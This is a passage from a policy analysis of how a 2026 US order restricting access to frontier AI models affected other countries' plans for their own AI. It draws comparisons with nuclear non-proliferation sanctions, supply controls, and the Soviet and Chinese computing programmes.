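France announced more AI funding for computing power, research and businesses in the week after the order. The money comes from France 2030, an existing investment programme, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. The French domestic intelligence agency also decided to end its contract with the American data-analytics company Palantir. Both decisions could reduce dependence on American suppliers, but neither starts work on a frontier model. *Fable 5* (Szczepanski, 2026) notes that the EU had presented its technological sovereignty package days before the order.

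The European Future AI Lab is the most likely exception. European countries have agreed to set it up with companies to work on frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and is due to start in the second quarter of 2027. It would be premature to call the lab a response to the order, because reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers, which is the lab's purpose, was already European policy. The start date is, however, consistent with a decision made after June.

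Graylin and Rosenwasser see responses elsewhere too. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised its borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model. The Japanese laboratory Sakana then promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence. They may be right about the advertising, and perhaps even the release dates, but nobody trains a competitive large model from scratch in a day, so the order can't have caused Zhipu to start GLM-5.2. Rio's model was adapted from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba.

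A slower effect is still possible. Governments often take more than six months to fund a large project, and the order may have helped existing programmes survive budget cuts or attract partners. The first serious denial should also raise the strategic value (R) of a home project more than later ones do. But this denial was short and Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so there was less loss for a home project to insure against.

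### Running a model and training one

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries outside the United States and China can realistically control how they run AI, but can't keep pace with the leaders in training models. A country can store the weights of a good open model and run it in its own data centres, so that no foreign government can switch it off. They estimate that such a system would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. India already supports models for Indian languages, and Japan is paying for selected domestic models as a fallback.

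Their figures support the claim about running models. They cite a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its largest open model, Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million would buy 30 to 50 sets of 64 chips, before staff and electricity. That might be enough for a government's most sensitive work, but not for a whole economy.

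The claim about training depends more on what counts as keeping up. According to the estimates they cite, the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and will reach $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Matching last year's best model should therefore cost between a seventh (2.4 × 2.8 = 6.8) and a tenth (3.5 × 2.8 = 9.9) as much as a new frontier run. In late 2027, that would be about $100 million to $440 million.

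The European Future AI Lab could pay for a run of that size from its first €1 billion. Kimi K3 also suggests that this is enough money, since its training cluster cost an estimated $200 million to $300 million, though that estimate, based on its published weights, is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that a determined state can always build last year's model, but they think this is inadequate for cybersecurity because an attacker may have this year's model. K3's results on the ExploitBench test support that concern. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about half of them.

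The estimates leave out the cost of failed experiments and of researchers, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs. They also assume that a newcomer knows the leaders' methods, which it may not be able to buy. But costs may now be growing more slowly, as Woodward and Rogoyski themselves note, which would make catching up cheaper in later years.

Money is less clearly an obstacle for the EU as a whole than for a small state. The data-centre programme should attract at least €20 billion of private investment on top of €10 billion from governments, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. At the prices above, €30 billion would buy at least six clusters of 100,000 chips. However, Europe will spread the money over several sites, years and groups of users, while American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres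 in 2026 alone. If costs rise at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, frontier training would also become six to twelve times as expensive during two years of planning and building.

Countries that spend heavily on AI can still depend on American hardware. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, for its own data centres. A European model running there would still be vulnerable to a ban on chip exports, but the chips already installed would keep working, giving Europe time to react.

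Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guaranteed access to American models while maintaining a domestic fallback. They doubt that guarantees alone will satisfy allies, since Europe built its own satellite navigation system despite decades of alliance with the United States.

### Did the order help China?

*Fable of the Mythos Saga* (July 2026), from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argues that ad hoc controls on American models could help China, an analysis that Woodward and Rogoyski draw on. An unexplained letter leaves customers unable to predict which model they will lose next, and the closest alternatives are Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have already built national models on Qwen. They also report that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects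 customers to many models, rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026.

Most of that rise came before June, so it can't be used to measure the order's effect. Price is an obvious reason for the rise. Gordon (2026) reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a fourteenfold difference. The order gave customers another reason to switch, but measuring its effect would require comparing similar customers before and after 12 June. A country that switches to a Chinese open model has less need to train its own, so the order may have helped Chinese laboratories without leading to any new frontier projects elsewhere.

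The best argument for the order is that, given what officials knew on 12 June, waiting looked more dangerous than acting. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic had said that an early version of its strongest model could find serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers without help. If a jailbreak had opened such abilities to anyone with an account, waiting two weeks for test results could have done great harm, whereas a mistaken shutdown sent customers back to an older model for eighteen days. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation between laboratories and the government. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that, without a comprehensive federal law on AI, Washington has few options beyond improvised uses of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the policy but grant that a hostile actor could use such a model against financial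 systems and infrastructure.

This argument justifies a quick pause better than it justifies the order's actual terms. The department could have asked for a general pause while it tested the jailbreak, without a nationality rule that applied to Anthropic's own engineers. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) also says that export controls have historically worked much less well on software and data than on physical goods. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to withhold than a program that users can copy, as the shutdown showed. But if Anthropic's tests are right, foreigners could get the same vulnerabilities and exploit code from Kimi K2.7.

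Chinese models may not remain a dependable alternative. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. Beijing could not recall weights that others have already downloaded, but it could stop companies from publishing new ones. If it did, middle powers would have to rely on ageing copies or on American permission. That would give them a much stronger reason to pay to train their own models than eighteen days without Fable did.

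## What did sanctions and supply controls do to nuclear weapons programmes?

No government has yet threatened a middle power with penalties for training its own frontier model. Governments that considered building nuclear weapons have faced similar threats since the 1970s, and political scientists have studied their decisions closely. American threats probably kept some states that depended on the United States from starting a weapons programme, but sanctions seldom ended one that was already running. Controls on nuclear equipment mostly delayed programmes. The chip controls on China are more like these equipment controls than like threats of sanctions, because Washington has not offered to lift them if Chinese laboratories stop training frontier models.

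### States that never started a programme

In the 1960s, some forecasters expected 20 to 25 states to have nuclear weapons soon (Scheinman 2021). Nine have them today. Nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studied the gap between forecast and outcome.

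*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) attributes much of this decline to American law. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to states that traded in the technology for making bomb material without accepting full international inspections. Presidents could still grant waivers, but they now had to decide publicly to overlook a friendly country's programme, which made the threat of sanctions more credible.

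Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions deterred nuclear weapons programmes, using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own data on American sanctions against such programmes. He measured how much each country depended on the United States for its economy and security, using factors such as trade, aid and American troops. Dependent states became less likely to pursue weapons once the threat was credible, as they should have if it worked. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that this deterrent effect largely explains the fall in new programmes.

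American troops could also discourage a programme by making a bomb less necessary. But the troops were there before the 1970s, and American protection looked less dependable after the Vietnam War, so protection alone can't easily explain why dependent states lost interest in nuclear weapons during that decade.

A bigger problem for Miller's argument is that the American laws were in force for almost the same period as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, discusses this problem. In it, Matthew Fuhrmann notes that Miller got similar results after accounting for which countries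 had ratified the treaty. But the treaty may have changed what all governments expected, including those that had not joined, and that effect would be hard to separate statistically from the effect of the American laws.

### How often did sanctions end a programme?

Miller's book finds that sanctions ended a running programme in only 3 of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. The selection effect may explain this low rate. If the threat of sanctions deterred the governments with the most to lose, the ones that went ahead were mostly isolated or unusually determined, and sanctions then had little effect on them. If the threat deterred, say, eight states from starting, counting them would raise the rate to 11 of 30, or 37 per cent. Nobody knows how many states were deterred, because a government that decides against a bomb has little reason to announce that it considered one.

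Even the count of 3 of 22 depends on judgement. Fuhrmann writes that South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Iran all gave way under sanctions, at least for a time, so the count must leave out at least one of them. Including one more would raise the rate to 18 per cent.

Researchers have had the same dispute about sanctions in general. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and their co-authors, classed about a third of 204 sanctions episodes since the First World War as successes. It scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9. Both scores therefore had to be at least 3 (4 × 2 is only 8), but a partial result with a substantial contribution from sanctions was enough.

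Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases. Pape accepted 5 of the 40. He attributed 18 others to military force and found that in 8 the target had never conceded. The rest were trade disputes or too unclear to judge. His reclassification lowered the success rate from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. Neither count treats delay as a success, although delay is the main thing a supply control can achieve.

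### Supply controls and home-made centrifuges

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either is usually the hardest part of a programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the leading exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of the equipment used to make these materials.

Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that even where such controls did not block a programme outright, they slowed it and so gave governments more opportunities to give up. Koch treats a nuclear programme as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back, as the continuation rule does. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a new leader, a budget crisis or a reduced threat from a neighbour will end a programme. If the programme needs ten years to produce a weapon, it has a 40 per cent chance of ending first. If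 controls stretch it to twenty years without directly changing anyone's mind, that chance rises to 64 per cent.

R. Scott Kemp is much more sceptical in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the useful form of uranium from the rest. He argues that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes but still considered controls useful in some cases, such as Libya and Iraq.

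Koch and Kemp are partly answering different questions. Kemp asks what a competent team could build, while Koch asks what happened to governments that had to wait. Both can be right if the states that relied most on imports had the weakest engineers. But Kemp's argument implies that delays will get shorter as basic engineering improves around the world, so there will be fewer chances for a programme to end before it succeeds.

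How well controls work also depends on the suppliers. In her review of Miller's book, Jayita Sarkar notes that the United States found it extremely hard to control the nuclear trade in the 1970s and 1980s, when France and West Germany were selling technology that Washington opposed. Braun and Chyba describe secret supply rings connecting Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea, which let countries cut off by the main exporters supply one another. Salisbury documents North Korea's large advances in ballistic missiles despite an embargo on missile technology. Eliza Gheorghe argues that rivalry between great powers also affects supply, in work on the nuclear market that Early (2020) assesses in *Article Review 136*.

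### A threat also needs a promise

Sanctions can influence a decision only if continuing brings a penalty that stopping would avoid. In the terms of the continuation rule, a government should go on if

p(V + R) − C > (a − b)L

where L is the damage sanctions would do, a is the chance of suffering it if the programme continues and b is the chance of suffering it even if the programme stops. A bomb has almost no commercial value, so V is zero. Suppose the programme has an even chance of producing a weapon worth 100 to the government, at a remaining cost of 30. Without sanctions it is worth 20.

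| Chance of sanctions if it continues (a) | Chance of sanctions if it stops (b) | Extra expected loss from continuing, if L = 40 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 32 | Stop |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 | Continue |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 16 | Continue |

Threats and promises therefore fail in the same way when the target doubts that the other side will follow through. Miller's early work concerns threats. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), which Miller wrote for CNAS, argues that the United States has undermined its own promises by punishing adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003 largely because it wrongly believed the programmes were still active. Bell et al. (2023) make the related point that agreement between the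 two main American parties used to give Washington's commitments long-term credibility.

Researchers disagree about whether rewards work better than penalties. In *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics (2018) analysed more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year, between 1945 and 2012. She concluded that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, because they made the target feel less secure. In *The Right Tool* (2021), she favours offers of lasting cooperation. Miller finds rewards less effective than sanctions, citing France and Pakistan. In his review of Miller's book, Andrew Coe objects that both countries expected to receive the rewards whatever they did, so the offers did not fairly test whether rewards work. Petrovics's comparison also has a weakness, because governments tend to coerce their enemies and reward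 their friends, and friends are easier to persuade.

The chip controls on China barely use this mechanism. A Chinese laboratory that gave up frontier training still couldn't import Nvidia's best chips, so a and b are about equal and the right-hand side of the rule is close to zero. The controls can make the project harder and more expensive, but they give its sponsor no separate reason to stop.

### Four contrasting cases

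South Korea and Taiwan form one of the four cases here, because both stopped under pressure from the ally that protected them.

| Programme | How far it got | Who applied pressure | The offer | What leaders probably wanted it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | A contract for a French plant to extract plutonium | United States, Canada | Continued alliance and help with civil reactors | Insurance against American withdrawal |
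| Taiwan, 1960s to 1988 | A reactor suited to making plutonium, and work on extracting it | United States | Continued security ties and civil nuclear supplies | Defence against China |
| Libya, until 2003 | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design, but no enriched uranium | United States, Britain, United Nations | An end to isolation, and informal security assurances | Deterrence and prestige, later bargaining value |
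| North Korea | Six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 | United States, then the United Nations | Fuel, two power reactors and better relations | Survival of the regime |
| Iran | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent, no known weapon | United States, Europe, United Nations | Sanctions relief in return for limits | Officially energy; probably also a weapons option and leverage |

#### South Korea and Taiwan

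Scheinman credits American pressure with an outsized role in both cases. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began seeking nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country in 1971. When his government arranged to buy the French plant, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the wider relationship, including finance for power reactors. Seoul cancelled it in January 1976. Park wanted a bomb in case he lost American protection, but pursuing one had become the most likely way to lose that protection. The threat therefore reduced the programme's strategic value (R) as well as adding a penalty, which few other restrictions can do.

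Taiwan gave in less completely. It promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, and the following year Washington made it dismantle some of its equipment. Secret work resumed in the 1980s and ended in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist, defected to the United States with evidence of it. Washington then had the reactor shut down.

Miller's explanation is that South Korea and Taiwan started before the American laws of the 1970s and didn't expect sanctions. That fits South Korea and Taiwan's first attempt, but it can't explain why Taiwan tried again after the laws were in force. Julia Macdonald suggests two better explanations in her contribution to Saunders and colleagues. Taiwan may have feared that the United States would abandon it whether or not it complied, or it may have thought it could hide the work. Even a highly dependent government may persist if it expects to escape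 detection.

#### Libya

Libya bought most of its programme from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It ordered enough parts for about 10,000 centrifuges but had assembled only small test groups. In the continuation rule, its chance of success (p) was low and its cost to complete was high, so giving up meant losing little that worked.

Muammar Gaddafi announced the end of Libya's nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. Libya had brought up its weapons in secret talks with American officials in 1999, four years before the invasion of Iraq, which some credit for the decision. It approached Britain about them in March 2003, the month of the invasion. Others point to the interception that October of a ship carrying centrifuge parts, which exposed Libya's purchases. Libya also badly wanted an end to American restrictions on its oil industry. The United Nations had imposed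 sanctions over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, but it suspended them in 1999 and lifted them in September 2003, so they could not have been the main pressure in the final three months. American sanctions were still in force, and most of them ended in 2004.

Fear of attack and hope of sanctions relief both gave Gaddafi reason to disarm, so the case can't show which was decisive. It does show that a government may give up a struggling programme for an offer it believes. In 2011, eight years after Gaddafi accepted the offer, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow him. That year, North Korean officials said publicly that disarmament had left Libya open to attack.

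#### North Korea

North Korea's longest known halt in plutonium production came from the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which it froze its plutonium programme for eight years in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and a gradual easing of sanctions. According to CNAS, the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, North Korea then began a secret enrichment programme, and the United States abandoned the agreement. North Korea was also under military pressure when it accepted the deal, since American officials had seriously considered bombing its plutonium-producing reactor in 1994.

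North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first weapon in 2006. By the time the United Nations imposed its broadest sanctions, in 2016 and 2017, North Korea had already tested several weapons and had little work left to complete a basic arsenal. The sanctions cut its exports sharply. But China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, has had reasons to prevent a collapse on its border, and the United States had almost no trade or aid to withdraw. Miller's argument implies that sanctions will fail against insulated states like North Korea.

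When talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un collapsed in Hanoi in 2019, the two sides were bargaining over how much sanctions relief North Korea would get for closing its main nuclear complex. Kim was offering to give up facilities but keep his weapons. Restrictions imposed after a country has built nuclear weapons have to get its government to give them up, which is harder than getting it to stop before it finishes.

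#### Iran

Iran revived its nuclear work during its war with Iraq in the 1980s and bought centrifuge designs from the Khan network. According to a 2007 American intelligence assessment, it stopped organised work on weapon design in 2003, under international pressure, after the exposure of a secret enrichment plant. It then suspended enrichment during talks with European governments and resumed in 2006. This change of direction kept the option of a bomb open. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) examines why states often wait for years with the capacity to make weapons and how they can use that capacity in bargaining.

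Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew despite sanctions. It had about 160 centrifuges in its pilot plant in 2003 and about 19,000 installed ten years later, after four rounds of United Nations sanctions. In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, and American penalties pushed other buyers to cut back. Fuhrmann suggests that Iran gave in, at least for a time, because sanctions by this broad coalition hurt more than Iran had expected. In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped out almost all its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

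The United States also dropped its earlier demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether, and accepted a limited programme in the agreement. The sanctions probably brought Iran to a deal that it would have rejected without this concession, but we can't tell from this case what sanctions could have achieved alone.

In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement and restored its sanctions, although, as CNAS notes, the evidence showed that Iran was still complying. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. The programme shrank when Iran accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and grew after the relief ended. This comparison is better than most in the field because it covers one country over a single decade, though Iran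 also had a new president from 2021 and its enemies were attacking its facilities throughout.

Sabotage and military attack work differently from sanctions, because they destroy equipment whatever the government decides. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Assassins killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists. These attacks lowered p and raised C, but they may have raised R by making Iran feel less safe. Iran first enriched uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its main enrichment plant.

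In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring United Nations sanctions, which came back into force in late September. In autumn 2026 CNAS commentary described continuing diplomacy around a war between the United States and Iran. Any pause in enrichment since June 2025 could reflect ruined plants, fear of more bombing or economic pressure. Outside observers cannot separate these causes, so the evidence on how sanctions alone affect Iran's decisions ends in June 2025.

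### How far the comparison carries to AI

States pay for nuclear weapons and earn nothing from them. An AI laboratory sells its models, so it can continue for commercial reasons even if its government loses interest. Relying on sales also makes it vulnerable in a way that a nuclear weapons programme is not, because governments can keep it out of foreign markets. ByteDance and Tencent have far more to lose from broad sanctions than North Korea's nuclear agency did, but the chip controls don't restrict most of their foreign business.

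A president can also end a nuclear programme with one order, but China has at least six important AI laboratories. When 01.AI gave up frontier training, its researchers moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. A foreign government that wanted to deter frontier AI work in China would have to persuade Beijing to restrain Chinese companies and then check that it had done so.

Chips look like a better target for supply controls than centrifuges, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. Kemp's argument depends on a simple 1960s centrifuge that small teams can copy. But a laboratory can rent chips on another continent and bring home only the finished model, whereas a restricted state has to obtain the uranium itself.

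The largest technical difference is that physics fixes the amount of enrichment a bomb requires, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls as algorithms improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that it halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years. A tenant renting the 758 H100s that the remote-access rule allows without a licence could complete that run in just under six months. The rate may not last, but even half of it would make a fixed limit on computing power ineffective within a decade.

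AI projects also have no agreed threshold for success. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. "The frontier" means whatever the best AI laboratories can do that year. A laboratory two years behind has failed by that standard, though it may have a model that would have led the world in 2024. Calculating an AI equivalent of Miller's 3 in 22 would require choosing a fixed level of capability first.

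Politics may matter more than any of this. Coe argues in his review that the nuclear regime worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both gained from it. If one superpower had let its friends have the bomb, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence. They therefore cooperated to restrain everyone else. With the chip controls, one great power is instead trying to restrain the other. Miller's finding also suggests that threats work best on dependent states. If Washington threatened countries that train their own frontier models, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would be much more likely to comply than China, whose models worry Washington most.

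### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the chip controls into a regime with conditions that states could meet. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant. A state found non-compliant could regain access by correcting the problem.

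Members would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owner in a registry, then make each holder responsible for passing chips on properly, with random audits. Later chips might let inspectors verify their location. An inspector's computer would send a chip a coded question and time the reply, which would take measurably longer if the chip had moved from Europe to China. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only at the last stage.

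Belfield's design would promise continued access to states that comply, which the present controls do not. In the earlier formula, this would greatly reduce b, a compliant state's chance of losing access anyway. Nuclear history gives this some support, since *Supply to Deny* argues that exports of civil nuclear technology helped to strengthen non-proliferation. The limits would also be less demanding than the NPT's. Compliant states could still train frontier models if they reported their largest runs and met the standards, so most laboratories would have to accept supervision but would not have to stop.

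He also makes a good argument that a few governments could run the scheme, because AI chip production is so concentrated. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. A training run at the scale he considers possible by 2030 would also be hard for any state to hide, since it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity.

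Smaller training runs are harder to control. Belfield uses 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny. If the estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3 are right, it needed at most a third of that, on about 4,500 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems. But to keep states below a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and so cover many more companies each year. He acknowledges that major algorithmic advances would weaken his case.

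Events since 2024 have weakened two of his other assumptions. That year he described smuggling as relatively small and a Chinese supply of advanced chips as years if not decades away. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and Huawei now ships AI chips in large numbers. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, so his second claim still holds for the most advanced chips. He also argues that states can't stockpile chips for long because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Yet in October 2026, almost three years after Nvidia announced the H200, servers with that chip cost far more in China than they had a year earlier.

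Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would create a hierarchy of trusted and untrusted states, a long-standing complaint about the NPT, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Cheating is also a danger, because if one member secretly trained a powerful model and kept its chips, others would have less reason to comply. Kaplow found that between 1968 and 2010, members of the nuclear regime were more likely to pursue weapons when others had recently committed more violations.

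The agreement could probably hold American allies to common standards, because they depend on imported chips and share some of Washington's fears. Holding China to them would be harder. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, partly because Beijing objects to the chip controls, but a regime that excludes the second-largest developer can only slow it down. Bringing China in would mean offering chips in return for inspections, and that offer has lost value since 2024. Beijing has already kept out most of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, even though they didn't come with inspections.

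## What did denied technology do to state computing and space programmes?

State programmes to build computers, rockets and navigation satellites resemble frontier AI projects more closely than nuclear weapons programmes do, because their products have civilian customers and nuclear weapons have none. The Soviet Union, China, India and the European Union all persisted with such programmes after other states withheld technology, or when they feared that might happen, but they were much less successful at catching up. Soviet computers fell further behind, and India needed two decades to match a rocket engine that Russia had nearly taught it to build. In several cases, the state was already working on a substitute before other states denied it any technology.

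### Soviet computers under CoCom

From 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Computers were among the most tightly controlled goods, though CoCom never banned them completely. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) reports that under the 1967 rules, only the smallest model of IBM's System/360 family qualified for export. The Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975, according to Time. But the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell Moscow its Cyber 76, because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency relied on a related model.

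The Soviet Union had started close to the leaders. By 1951 its engineers had built the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). Soviet officials at the time treated computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, while American companies found a huge market in business records. When Soviet planners wanted computers for administration too, they needed a family of compatible machines, so that customers could move to a larger one without rewriting their programs. The first attempt, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program, and factories probably made fewer than 1,000, while IBM built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

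On 30 December 1967 the Soviet leadership ordered a new family of compatible computers, later known as Ryad, and allowed the use of foreign technology. According to the CIA, five East European allies joined in 1969, when the partners apparently made the final decision to follow IBM's design. The main attraction was software. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for the System/360, and Goodman thought the West had no effective way to withhold them because thousands of users around the world had copies. Soviet and East European engineers designed their own machines to run these programs rather than reproducing IBM's circuits.

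The Soviet Ryad programme continued, but it fell further behind. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964, and the Soviet Union announced production of the first Ryad computers eight years later. IBM's next family, the System/370, came out in 1970. Goodman expected production of the Ryad equivalents to begin between 1979 and 1982, nine to twelve years behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. It projected that the lead would increase slightly during the rest of the decade.

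The gap in quantity was even larger. By Cappiello's figures, the Soviet Union made 5,800 computers between 1966 and 1970. In 1967 IBM was installing more than 1,200 System/360s a month, enough to match those five years of Soviet production in less than five months.

#### How much of the lag did CoCom cause?

Goodman attributes most of the lag to the Soviet system. Managers earned bonuses for the number of processors they shipped, so they neglected printers, storage and repairs. Travel bans kept Soviet engineers from learning what Western colleagues would have freely told them. At one agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, a Ryad computer without air conditioning kept overheating, and the institute's machines ran for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. More imports would not have helped that institute much. The nine reasons the CIA's summary gives for the Soviet lag include secrecy,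 production quotas and poor customer support, but not Western export controls.

The history of a factory in Yerevan supports this view. A Japanese company built it to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation, and handed it over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. The company stopped making this kind of memory the same year. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but the CIA reports that it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, about 4 per cent of capacity, because the quality of Soviet metals was too poor.

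Still, the CIA thought that buying complete factories or detailed know-how could temporarily narrow a particular gap, so withholding them presumably did some harm. In *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper written after the Cold War, Goodman, Levin and colleagues say that security policies on both sides forced Soviet supercomputer designers to work largely on their own. Soviet industry never reliably mass-produced chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while American companies were putting over a million on a chip. Soviet designers partly made up for this by running many slow processors in parallel and improving their algorithms. The paper's Russian authors considered the results very successful for high-priority work.

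Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture, and Goodman calls them the most successful at it, so copying a leader's design doesn't necessarily make a country fall behind. But Japan had competing companies and demanding customers as well as access to Western components, so the comparison can't separate the effect of CoCom from that of central planning.

#### Did looser controls do more damage?

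Cappiello argues that the Soviet Union abandoned much of its own computer research because Western controls had loosened. Within months of the US decision to license some low-performance production lines for Eastern Europe, the Soviet government adopted the 1967 resolution. Several leading engineers objected. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who wanted to develop Soviet designs, resigned in 1970 and later said his country had chosen the wrong path. On this account, partial access to foreign technology weakened domestic research more than a complete ban would have. The Chinese government seems to have roughly the same fear about imports of Nvidia's H200.

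Soviet engineers began designing computers around IBM's instruction set in 1966 or 1967, and East Germany began its own version in 1966, before the export rules were loosened. The System/360's success and the Ural's failure gave them good reason to do so regardless of what Washington licensed. The timing suggests that the looser rules may still have helped the advocates of copying win the argument. Original Soviet designs probably would not have done better, since they would have relied on the same factories, managers and repair service, without the benefit of IBM software.

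### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

In February 2015 the United States put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, saying they had contributed to nuclear weapons work. Intel then could not get a licence to supply new Xeon Phi processors for China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer at the time. The refusal became public in April. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using Chinese processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2.

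China was already developing TaihuLight's processor before the embargo, so this sequence is a weaker example of a restriction backfiring than it seems. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) says the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was already due to get the new chip. The same research centre had used an earlier ShenWei chip in a 2011 supercomputer, and spent the next five years developing a version about 20 times as fast. Fourteen months would also have been very little time to design a new processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them and get the machine running.

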